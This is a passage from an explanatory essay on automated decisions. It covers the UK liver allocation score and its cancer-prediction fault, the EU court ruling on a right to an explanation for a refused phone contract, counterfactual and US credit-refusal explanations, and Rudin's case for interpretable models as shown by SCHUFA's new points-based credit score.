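Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula for patients without cancer has a baseline one-year survival of 70%, and that a patient's blood results give an exponent of 1.5. Her predicted survival is 0.70^1.5, or 59%. The cancer formula has a baseline of 90%. If she had the same blood results and a large tumour, her exponent would be 2 and her predicted survival would be 0.90², or 81%. A doctor who read only the cancer formula would see that larger tumours raise the risk of death, as they should. The doctor would have to put the same patient through both formulas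 to see the absurd result that her predicted survival is higher with cancer than without it.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the two formulas disagreed because they were based on different groups of people, and that the cancer patients may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The launch presentation would not have aroused suspicion, because the patient with cancer had the highest score of its three examples, at 764.

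*The Lancet* published two replies defending the score, which a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They added that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, which the critics preferred, also has problems with cancer patients.

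The fault was in the prediction of how long patients would live without a transplant. The argument about recurrence concerns life after a transplant, so it does not explain the fault, though it could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority. Stable livers do not explain it either, because the formulas already included blood tests of liver function and the comparison held those constant.

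Officials had noticed the effect well before the critics published its cause. The committee monitoring the scheme grew concerned that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which oversees allocation policy, agreed to review their access. Officials could detect the problem by counting offers by type of patient, but finding the cause required comparing the formulas.

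### Did the score save lives?

Allen, Taylor and colleagues make the main case for the scheme in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In the scheme's first two years, the score determined who was offered 68% of livers from brain-dead donors. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival after joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. The 2024 study of age also reports that death rates evened out across age groups as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones.

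Later figures are less impressive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of adults who joined the list in the years before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since the scheme began, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic and changes in the supply of livers make these years hard to compare. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

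It is also unclear how much of the early improvement came from the score, because the scheme replaced regional with national allocation at the same time. The developers helped clarify this by simulating four ways of allocating livers from the 629 donors in 2013 to 1,287 people who joined the list that year.

| Method | Died or became too ill | Patient-years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regional scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
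| Shortest predicted survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest predicted survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Greatest benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

In the simulation, ranking by need alone prevented as many deaths as ranking by benefit, but ranking by benefit added 75 patient-years, or about three weeks per person. The totals average roughly four years per person, which suggests that the simulation also left out survival beyond five years. If so, it could not have shown what younger patients lost.

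These results support the national scheme over the old one, but they do not show whether its treatment of age is fair. Favouring older patients who would die sooner makes sense if the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, but the five-year limit defeats the aim of gaining as many years of life as possible. However, removing the limit would give the liver in the invented example to someone who could expect to live nine years without it, while the 62-year-old would probably die within three. Giving the older patient this liver and the younger one a later liver might save both.

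That argument depends on younger patients being able to wait, and the records are poor evidence of this. Once a patient has a transplant, nobody can observe how long she would have lived without it. Centres used to treat their sickest patients first, so the patients who waited a long time in the records are disproportionately those whose doctors thought they could. As with the asthma patients, past treatment decisions may make a dangerous condition look safer than it is.

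Waiting can also harm patients who survive. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, a patient who received a liver at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year.

### Repairing the score

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formulas on 4 October 2022. Its statisticians had started with newer records that included 1,234 cancer patients, almost twice as many as before. An early version gave cancer patients scores that doctors on the working group found reasonable, but its scores for other patients did not match clinical opinion, and the statisticians then tested data from a longer period. In May 2023 the service removed hospital inpatient status from the formulas for people without cancer. Neither change lifted the five-year limit.

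A formal review followed, and in March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. That September the reviewers presented draft recommendations, and *NLOS*, a response from the charity PSC Support, describes several of them. The reviewers recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, and that it have a simpler design, a tool that lets people calculate scores, and an appeals process. They also proposed measuring need more broadly than by the risk of death, possibly including quality of life, although they acknowledged a lack of validated ways to measure quality of life.

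Changing how the score uses age would not by itself correct the target. If the developers deleted age and kept the five-year limit, patients of 30 and 62 with the same disease and test results would get the same score. The younger patient would no longer lose priority because of her age, but the score would still not count the decades she stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues would collect better data or adjust the formula so that recipients' ages match what society considers fair, rather than drop age, though they concede that dropping it may be easier to defend to the public.

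A public calculator would make appeals more useful. Centres have to update each patient's details at least every three months, and a patient who can see her score and the facts behind it can spot an outdated blood test. Outsiders could also compare the calculator's results with the live system to look for faults like the one in September 2019, when an untested software change altered the number of patients in the ranked list for eight days.

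In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced at the end of the year that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the researchers who exposed the cancer fault. Doctors have used livers from donors whose hearts have stopped to help patients whom the score leaves waiting, so the charity PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who receives those livers until the new scheme has proved fair. It has reason for caution, because the review found that some changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

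## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Sarah Meredith had to work out for herself how Britain's liver score affected her. In the European Union, a person turned down by an automated system can demand an explanation from the company responsible. The leading case on what that explanation must include concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

### What the credit agency disclosed

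An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025). Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such ratings to other companies, had produced the assessment. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the rating. The firm went to court, claiming that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

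The firm had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting", which does not reveal which facts counted for her and which against. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. The score indicated very good credit, yet the operator had received a rating that classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The firm's explanation was therefore probably not faithful, and seems to have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

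The ruling was final, but the firm gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the firm had met its obligations. CK appealed to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the firm ought to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check all this, the firm would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list suggests a table of points more than a neural network. If the firm did use such a table, the main obstacle to an explanation was secrecy rather than complexity.

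### Neither the formula nor every step

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires in such a case. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and Article 22(3) lets them give their point of view and contest the decision. On 27 February 2025 the judges held that these rights would not fully protect people unless they could understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it. They concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", whose existence academics had disputed for years.

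A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The judges ruled out "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or easy to understand. They added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. Both exclusions are clearly right for a deep network, but the clearest explanation of a short points table may be the formula and the applicant's own values. The judgment seems to allow that, because it refers to a complex formula.

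The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. They also said the firm must explain why the rating it gave the operator differed from the score it gave her. But they did not adopt the expert's list. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false explanations if applicants could not check them. Under the ruling a false explanation is unlawful, but an applicant may still need a regulator or court to discover that it is false.

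The ruling on trade secrets makes such checks easier. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must hand the material to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges held that a country cannot settle the question in advance. A court could, for example, read a firm's whole points table and show the applicant only the rows that applied to her. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that CK's dispute was for the national court to decide.

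Within two weeks of the ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, had written about it to the trade body for financial service firms. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* that in May an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. The agency had denied making automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The court disagreed, because other companies relied heavily on the agency's scores when deciding whether to offer a contract. In September the privacy campaign group noyb (2025) reported a similar decision about a refused energy contract. The data protection authority told the agency KSV1870 to disclose which data went into the applicant's score and how much each item mattered.

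However, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has held that the right to an explanation applies only when an automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect has actually been made, not when harm is merely possible. Someone who suspects that her score is wrong may therefore have to wait until a company turns her down before she can use Article 15(1)(h) to ask how the agency calculated it.

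### Are people owed reasons?

There is also a moral argument for explanations, separate from the regulation the judges were interpreting. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases it on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which is roughly the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. She argues that opaque decisions seriously threaten it, that explanations are necessary to protect it, and that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

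Suppose the firm had CK's address wrong. She could correct the mistake only if she knew that the firm had used her address in its decision. If the data were right but the firm had marked her down for being a woman, she would want to argue that sex should not count. If a missed bill had lowered her score, she would want to know how long it would stay on her record, so she could decide when to apply again.

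Vredenburgh argues for both causal explanations, which give the rules and facts that produced a decision, and normative explanations, which give the justification for those rules. The Court of Justice required only the causal kind, so the firm could satisfy the judgment by telling CK that her age had lowered her score, without defending the use of age.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas raised a related doubt in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguish inscrutable models, which are too complex to follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they should work. Better explanation methods help mainly with inscrutable models. A lender might, for example, mark down people who apply after midnight because such applicants defaulted more often in its records. A refused applicant could understand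 this rule and still not know whether it was reasonable. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model and why they made their choices. Such a record would have helped patients question the liver score's five-year limit.

*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, rejects the moral right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. One reason to take this view seriously is that other safeguards sometimes protect people better. It is much easier for an auditor with 10,000 decisions to find out whether a formula disadvantages women than for one woman with a refusal letter. A right to an explanation could also force a lender to give up an accurate model because nobody can produce reliable, checkable reasons for its outputs.

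An applicant can notice a mistake in her own file that an auditor would probably miss, so the case for a right to an explanation is strongest for mistakes of this kind. A right limited to these mistakes is also easy to satisfy. She needs the list of facts the company used and some indication of which ones hurt her, and a company can often provide both without understanding everything inside its model.

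### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

The court's suggestion about varying the data amounts to a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a method for producing such explanations. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, gives the example of a consumer who might have got the phone contract if she had held one fewer credit card. This kind of explanation does not describe the model's internal workings, so a company can offer one for a points table or a deep network.

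Wachter and colleagues treat finding the change as an optimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's real data, f the model and y′ the output she needed. The software looks for an altered applicant x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part is large when the altered applicant's output is far from y′, and the second, d, measures how much her data have changed. The number λ sets the balance between them. In practice the software raises λ until the altered applicant's output is close enough to y′, while keeping the change to her data as small as it can.

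To add up euros, late payments and years, the method needs a common scale. One that Wachter and colleagues use is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much customers typically differ on it. A change of €1,000 therefore counts as small if customers' incomes vary widely and as large if they are all similar. This distance also tends to favour changing one or two inputs a lot over changing all of them slightly, which makes the result easier to read.

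An invented credit score shows what the method leaves open:

score = 300 + 4 × (monthly income in hundreds of euros) − 60 × (late payments) + 5 × (years at address)

The pass mark is 400. An applicant with €2,500 a month, one late payment and four years at her address scores 300 + 100 − 60 + 20 = 360, so the lender refuses her. She needs another 40 points, which she could get in several ways. The table shows the size of each change twice, once assuming a typical income spread of €800 and once assuming €1,250. In both cases, the typical spread is one for late payments and four for years at an address.

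| Change | New score | Distance, income spread €800 | Distance, income spread €1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of €3,500 | 400 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| No late payment | 420 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twelve years at address | 400 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Income of €3,000 and eight years at address | 400 | 1.63 | 1.40 |

With the narrower spread, the explanation would be that she failed because of the late payment, and with the wider one, that she needed another €1,000 a month. The formula and her data are the same in both cases, and only the group of customers the developer used to set the scale differs. The developer may also have to make a more arbitrary choice, because if most customers have no late payments, the median absolute deviation for that input is zero, and the formula cannot divide by zero.

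All four statements are true, but they are useful for different things. If the payment wasn't late, she needs to hear about it so she can dispute it. If it was late, she can't undo it, and the income figure may be more helpful. Few people can act on advice to stay at the same address for another eight years. The lender decides which statement she gets, and it has a reason to prefer the one about income, because that one gives her nothing to dispute.

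Barocas, Selbst and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan discussed this power in a 2020 paper on the hidden assumptions behind such explanations. They also pointed out that changing one input in real life often changes others. Suppose the applicant takes a job in another city that pays €3,500. Her years at her current address drop to zero, so she scores 300 + 140 − 60 + 0 = 380, and the lender refuses her again. The lender described its formula accurately, but the formula contains nothing about how people get better-paid jobs.

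Wachter and colleagues recognised that a person might need several counterfactuals, and reporting a varied set would give the lender less influence over what she learns. For a score with three inputs, giving her the formula would be easier still, and she could then work out every alternative herself. The German credit bureau SCHUFA has moved in this direction with a simpler score.

A lender that reports only useful advice could also hide an applicant's best grounds for complaint. Software that looks for such advice will usually leave out changes that nobody can make, such as a change of sex or date of birth. But if CK would have got her contract as a man, that is the counterfactual she would most want her lawyer to see.

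A counterfactual also takes the scoring rule as given. The applicant learns that 40 more points would have been enough, but not whether a late payment should take away 60. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes several recent papers that criticise explanation methods on similar grounds. Three researchers in Germany show that the most popular methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, establish whether a decision was wrong. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". That description is fairer when the applicant objects to the rule, but it is too harsh when her file contains a false late payment, since a list of the facts that counted against her is enough to start a dispute.

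### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone used deep networks for credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let the lender say only that she failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, whereas the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

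The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It gives "age of automobile" as an acceptable reason, even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with her credit. Selbst and Barocas worried about nonintuitive decision rules of this kind.

The commentary also describes two ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. In the invented example, suppose that people who just pass have an average income of €3,000, half a late payment and two years at their address. The refused applicant is 30 points behind them on late payments and 20 behind on income, so late payments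 come first. Now suppose that all applicants average €3,800, half a late payment and six years. Compared with them, she is 52 points behind on income, 30 on late payments and 10 on years at her address, so income comes first. A lender may use either method, so American law leaves lenders some of the same freedom to choose reasons as counterfactuals do. An American notice does not even have to state how large a change the applicant would need.

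In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use a complex model if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against simply picking the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cut somebody's credit limit because of the kinds of shops she used, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. Such guidance can change with the government, and the bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself and does not depend on the guidance.

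States can also enforce rules on lending. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that its AI underwriting model risked unfairly refusing Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, partly because it used the loan default rate at each applicant's college. She also alleged that the company gave applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals. An applicant who receives the wrong reason is unlikely to notice that their college counted against them.

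### European rules at the end of 2026

Since CK's victory, the European Commission has tried to loosen the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. Regulators have read Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions, which protects people even if they never complain, and Rijo notes that the Commission has tried to change that reading. Its proposals on data law went well beyond technical adjustments. The Austrian Datenschutzbehörde's *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) predicted at least two to three years of negotiations, which would put a final text at the end of 2027 or later. Since 5 February 2026, Britain has permitted significant automated decisions as long as the company provides certain safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity.

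Borrowers in the EU gained stronger rights on 20 November 2026, when the revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. They can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment and for a person to review it. SmarterArticles points out that the directive applies when the assessment involves any automated processing, whereas the GDPR right applies only when the decision is based solely on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an employee approve each refusal. The directive probably would not have helped CK, though, because an ordinary phone contract is a service, not a loan.

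The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or help to recruit staff. The right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

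The right's starting date is uncertain. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union adopted a regulation that postponed the main requirements for these high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them, until 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. The July regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the right appears to have taken effect in August. But a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

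An exemption for older systems may matter more in the long run. Under the amended Act, operators of a high-risk system already in use before the main requirements take effect must follow the rules only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they change their systems. Read literally, the exemption also covers Article 86. A private bank that introduces a credit model before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never owe a refused borrower an explanation under the AI Act, although the borrower could still ask for one under the Consumer Credit Directive.

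## Simple credit scores in place of complex ones

The right to an explanation applies to whatever model a company uses, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather companies changed the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that decisions that can seriously harm people call for inherently interpretable models, because explanations of opaque models mislead and opaque models are rarely more accurate. SCHUFA, a credit agency with data on nearly every adult in Germany, came close to following this advice in March 2026, when it introduced a score that people can calculate themselves by adding twelve numbers.

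### The case against explaining opaque models

One common way to explain an opaque model is to train a second, simpler model to imitate it. Rudin argues that if the second model gives the same output as the original for every possible applicant, the lender can use the simple model instead. If the two agree only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. A refused applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones, so she has little reason to trust it.

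A simple model that imitates a complex one may also reach the same outputs in a different way. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

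Rudin's argument works against explanations that imitate a whole model, but not all explanations do. Software that searches for a counterfactual runs the lender's own model on altered data. Its finding that an applicant would have passed with one fewer late payment can be exactly true, even though the lender still needs the original model. Rudin's better objection to explanations of single decisions is that they leave too much out. She shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "dog" and one for a musical instrument, and they look essentially the same. Both show which parts of the image the network used, but neither explains the label. Still, an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a mistake in an applicant's file.

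### Does a readable model predict worse?

Rudin questions the usual defence of opaque models, which is that they predict better. The familiar diagram of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability appeared in a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and she points out that no data went into it and that its axes have no units. She had helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods her team tried differed by at most 1%. Reading the results and correcting the data improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were short.

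She also compares COMPAS, which requires more than 130 facts about a defendant, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Software found the list by searching for the model f that minimises

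(1/n) Σ [f is wrong about person i] + λ × (number of rules in f).

Here n is the number of people in the records, and the bracket equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Short models are also less prone to clerical mistakes. In a slide deck, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin calculates that if clerks enter 137 answers on each COMPAS form and get 1% of them wrong, 75% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. With 12 answers per form, 11% would.

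The most relevant test for lending was a 2018 competition run by FICO, the company behind America's best-known credit scores. Entrants received data on about 10,000 loan applicants, with 23 facts about each, such as the number of months since the last missed payment. FICO told them to build an opaque model that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team built a readable model instead. Its ten subscales each turn a few related facts into a risk score, and a final model combines the ten scores. A small neural network could have a similar structure, but Rudin's team chose which facts went into each unit and gave every unit a meaning.

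| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's team: ten subscales and a final score | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Best opaque model on each measure | 73% (boosted decision trees) | 0.80 (two-layer neural network) |
| IBM's entry: six questions | 71.8% | 0.62 |

The figures are Rudin's own, and her team's lead is too small to mean much. Even in a test on all 10,000 applicants, chance could move each accuracy figure by nearly a percentage point in either direction. But the readable model showed no measurable loss of accuracy, and neither did the additive model for pneumonia patients. IBM's entry won first prize but had a much lower AUC, which suggests that a developer can simplify too far. One of the 23 facts was an "external risk estimate". The name suggests that another model had already summarised part of each applicant's history, in which case nobody could trace the winning models' decisions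 fully back to that history.

Rudin suspects that accurate, readable models exist for many problems. Many quite different models may fit a limited set of records about equally well. She calls these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. This argument doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular problem, and finding one may take a lot of computing and expert time.

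Companies have little reason to look for readable models, since it is hard to charge for three rules that anybody can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

### Adding up a SCHUFA score

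German companies ask SCHUFA about people who want a loan, a bank account or a phone contract. It used to sell them a different score for each of six industries, and in 2022 it was still keeping the formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation, as Basic Thinking (2022) reported. Consumers saw another number, the basic score, which SCHUFA calculated from the industry scores. SCHUFA now says it never passed the basic score on to companies, so from 2006 onwards, people who checked their credit saw a number that no lender used. CK had a similar problem in her dispute with Dun & Bradstreet.

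The new score started on 17 March 2026 and uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 data points, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. A published table sets the points for each criterion, and the total ranges from 100 to 999. Two invented people, Jana and Karl, illustrate how the points add up on eight of the criteria. Jana is 24, has never missed a payment and moved three months ago for a job. Karl is 58 and has a mortgage on his home. He once failed to pay a bill despite several reminders, and settled it just over two years ago.

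| Criterion | Jana | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None: 264 | Settled two years ago: 152 |
| Time at current address | Three months: 0 | Over 20 years: 94 |
| Age of oldest credit card | No card: 24 | Over 15 years: 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Four years: 23 | Over 20 years: 69 |
| Inquiries about bank accounts and credit cards in the past year | One: 82 | None: 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | Two: 71 | One: 99 |
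| Instalment loan | Never had one: 9 | Repaid: 19 |
| Mortgage | No: 0 | Yes: 55 |
| **Total so far** | **473** | **686** |

The eight criteria in the table are worth up to 798 points. The other four are worth up to 201 and cover the newest line of credit, recent instalment loans, the time left on existing loans and an identity check. Even if Jana earned all 201 and Karl none, she would have 674 points, still fewer than Karl. The top class starts at 776, according to Expatica, so she cannot reach it this year however careful she is. If Karl had never settled his bill, he would have no score, because SCHUFA tells companies about an unpaid default instead of giving them a score.

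Jana can also work out the effect of a decision before she makes it. Suppose she applies for her first credit card, hoping to build a credit record. She loses the 24 points that SCHUFA gives people without a card and gets no points for the new one during its first six months. Unless she applies within 28 days of her last inquiry, the application also counts as a second inquiry, and she loses another 38 points. Her total on these criteria then falls by 62 points, and after a year, having the card still earns her one point less than having no card. A lender's letter with one counterfactual would probably not have warned her about this.

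### An unpublished comparison

SCHUFA replaced its previous scores partly because they dated from 2016, and since then people had taken out more small loans and used comparison websites more, which could trigger several credit inquiries in a row. The new score therefore counts inquiries within 28 days as one, and SCHUFA says the weight of inquiries has halved, from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. This is consistent with the published points, since the two inquiry criteria account for at most 216 of the 999. SCHUFA also argues that a customer and a bank adviser can talk as equals when they see the same score.

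SCHUFA's explanations of the reform give no figures on how well the new score predicts defaults compared with the old ones, and no such comparison appears to be publicly available. In principle, SCHUFA could easily make one by applying both formulas to the same people's past records and counting who later defaulted. Rudin's milder proposal would not require SCHUFA to do this, because only companies with opaque models would have to report results. But a readable model can be less accurate too, and that would hurt applicants as well as lenders. Suppose a lender refuses the lowest-scoring 10,000 of its 100,000 applicants, and that this group includes 1,500 future defaulters under the old score but only 1,400 under the new one. With the new score, the lender approves 100 more people who will default and refuses 100 more who would have paid.

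Around the middle of 2026, according to SCHUFA, about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new score, and SCHUFA expected about half to do so by the end of the year. The rest have until the end of 2028. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so the number of companies that have switched is only weak evidence of whether companies trust the new score. In the meantime, a customer who has added up her points may be dealing with a company that still uses a secret formula.

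Some secrecy may remain after the transition. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that banks could already buy a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights, and that SCHUFA planned more special scores. Companies could also get summary data drawn from up to 40 characteristics, such as a person's number of loans. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary on these findings, accepts that a bank cannot assess a €500,000 mortgage the way it assesses a €5,000 loan, but accuses SCHUFA of squandering trust by advertising complete transparency. dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the criticism. The demand for extra data suggests that twelve criteria are too few for some decisions, but this is a weak argument for keeping a mortgage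 score secret, because it could have a published table too.

### Downgraded without any change in their finances

In June 2026 the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) published complaints that its advice centres had received between March and May. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people whose rating fell from "excellent" to "acceptable", or from very good to "good", although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. Some asked SCHUFA why and received only general information about the method. The federation selected striking cases and notes that they cannot show how common such problems are.

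A new formula will always lower some people's ratings, so a lower rating is not in itself a mistake. SCHUFA replies that nobody can compare the new score with the basic score, because the criteria and their weights have changed. That is reasonable, but people still can't find out why their rating fell, because they can add up their new points but would also need the old formula. They also can't tell whether lenders now think less of them, because lenders never saw the basic score.

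One man in the report had more than €300,000 available, no debts and a score of 695. The list of criteria makes his case easy to understand, since none of the twelve concerns income or savings. For Rudin, one advantage of readable models is that people can see what a score leaves out and allow for it. A lender who knows that the SCHUFA score ignores savings can ask the man for a bank statement, whereas many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

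Readers of the table may also understand a criterion and still reject it. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one person asked the advice centre in Hesse. SCHUFA answers that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are statistically more likely to have trouble making payments. Publishing the points doesn't justify such a nonintuitive rule. The three-rule list has a worse version of this problem, because it predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, including those with no criminal record.

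Young people have the clearest grounds for complaint. According to Biallo, SCHUFA says it does not use age, origin, gender or name. But the length of a person's financial history is partly a proxy for age. A 22-year-old who opened her first account at 18 gets 23 of the 69 points for her oldest bank contract, and she can do nothing to speed this up. A consumer advice centre told the *Ostfriesen-Zeitung* that the complaint of unfairness to the young is only partly true. The table can't settle the matter, but it makes clear what to test, which is whether younger people default less often than older people with the same score. If they do, the score is too harsh on them.

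People can also find mistakes in their own files, although they may struggle to get them corrected. One man told his advice centre that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his address and would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate. If the file showed him living there for three months instead of ten years, the mistake would lower his score by 63 points. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that German law has required SCHUFA since 20 November 2026 to disclose what influences its score most. A month earlier, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four disputes over how fully SCHUFA must explain its scoring and sent the cases back to Dresden for new hearings.

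### Can people game a published score?

Rudin answers the old argument for keeping scores secret by saying that a score people can game is probably badly designed. The largest SCHUFA criterion, payment defaults, is hard to game because the only way to keep all 264 points is to avoid defaulting.

Other criteria are easier to game. Someone who takes out three credit cards over a year gets no points for account and card inquiries, but would get 82 by taking out all three within 28 days. SCHUFA itself advises people to apply within a limited period. The rule is fair to customers who compare several offers and accept one, but taking out three cards in a month is hardly less risky than taking them out over a year. A person can also get up to 81 points by keeping an old credit card they don't use.

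Moving house less often doesn't help anyone pay their bills either. If many people change their behaviour to gain points from the table, the points for such criteria will become less predictive. SCHUFA could detect this by checking whether people with a given score default more often than people with that score did at the launch. Few people will turn down a better flat for six points, so the effect will probably be modest.

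Some people already change their behaviour without trying to cheat. vzbv reports that consumers feel pressed to stay with their bank, electricity supplier or phone company because switching may lower their score. A formula that discourages people from looking for cheaper electricity does some harm even if it predicts defaults well. Switching may also have lowered their score under the secret formula, but they could not have known it.

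### Photographs, free text and driving

Rudin makes her strongest claim about accuracy for structured data with meaningful features, such as credit files. Someone has already decided that late payments matter and recorded them in their own column, so a short formula has useful facts to work with. A single pixel of a photograph, by contrast, means almost nothing, so a deep network has to build its own features from millions of pixels, and people struggle to understand those features.

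For images, Rudin and her colleagues have therefore tried to make the network itself more readable. During training, their network picks out parts of the photographs as prototypes, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the bird resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The prototypes are a faithful explanation because the network uses them to reach its answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on, and her slides include a version for judging breast lesions on mammograms.

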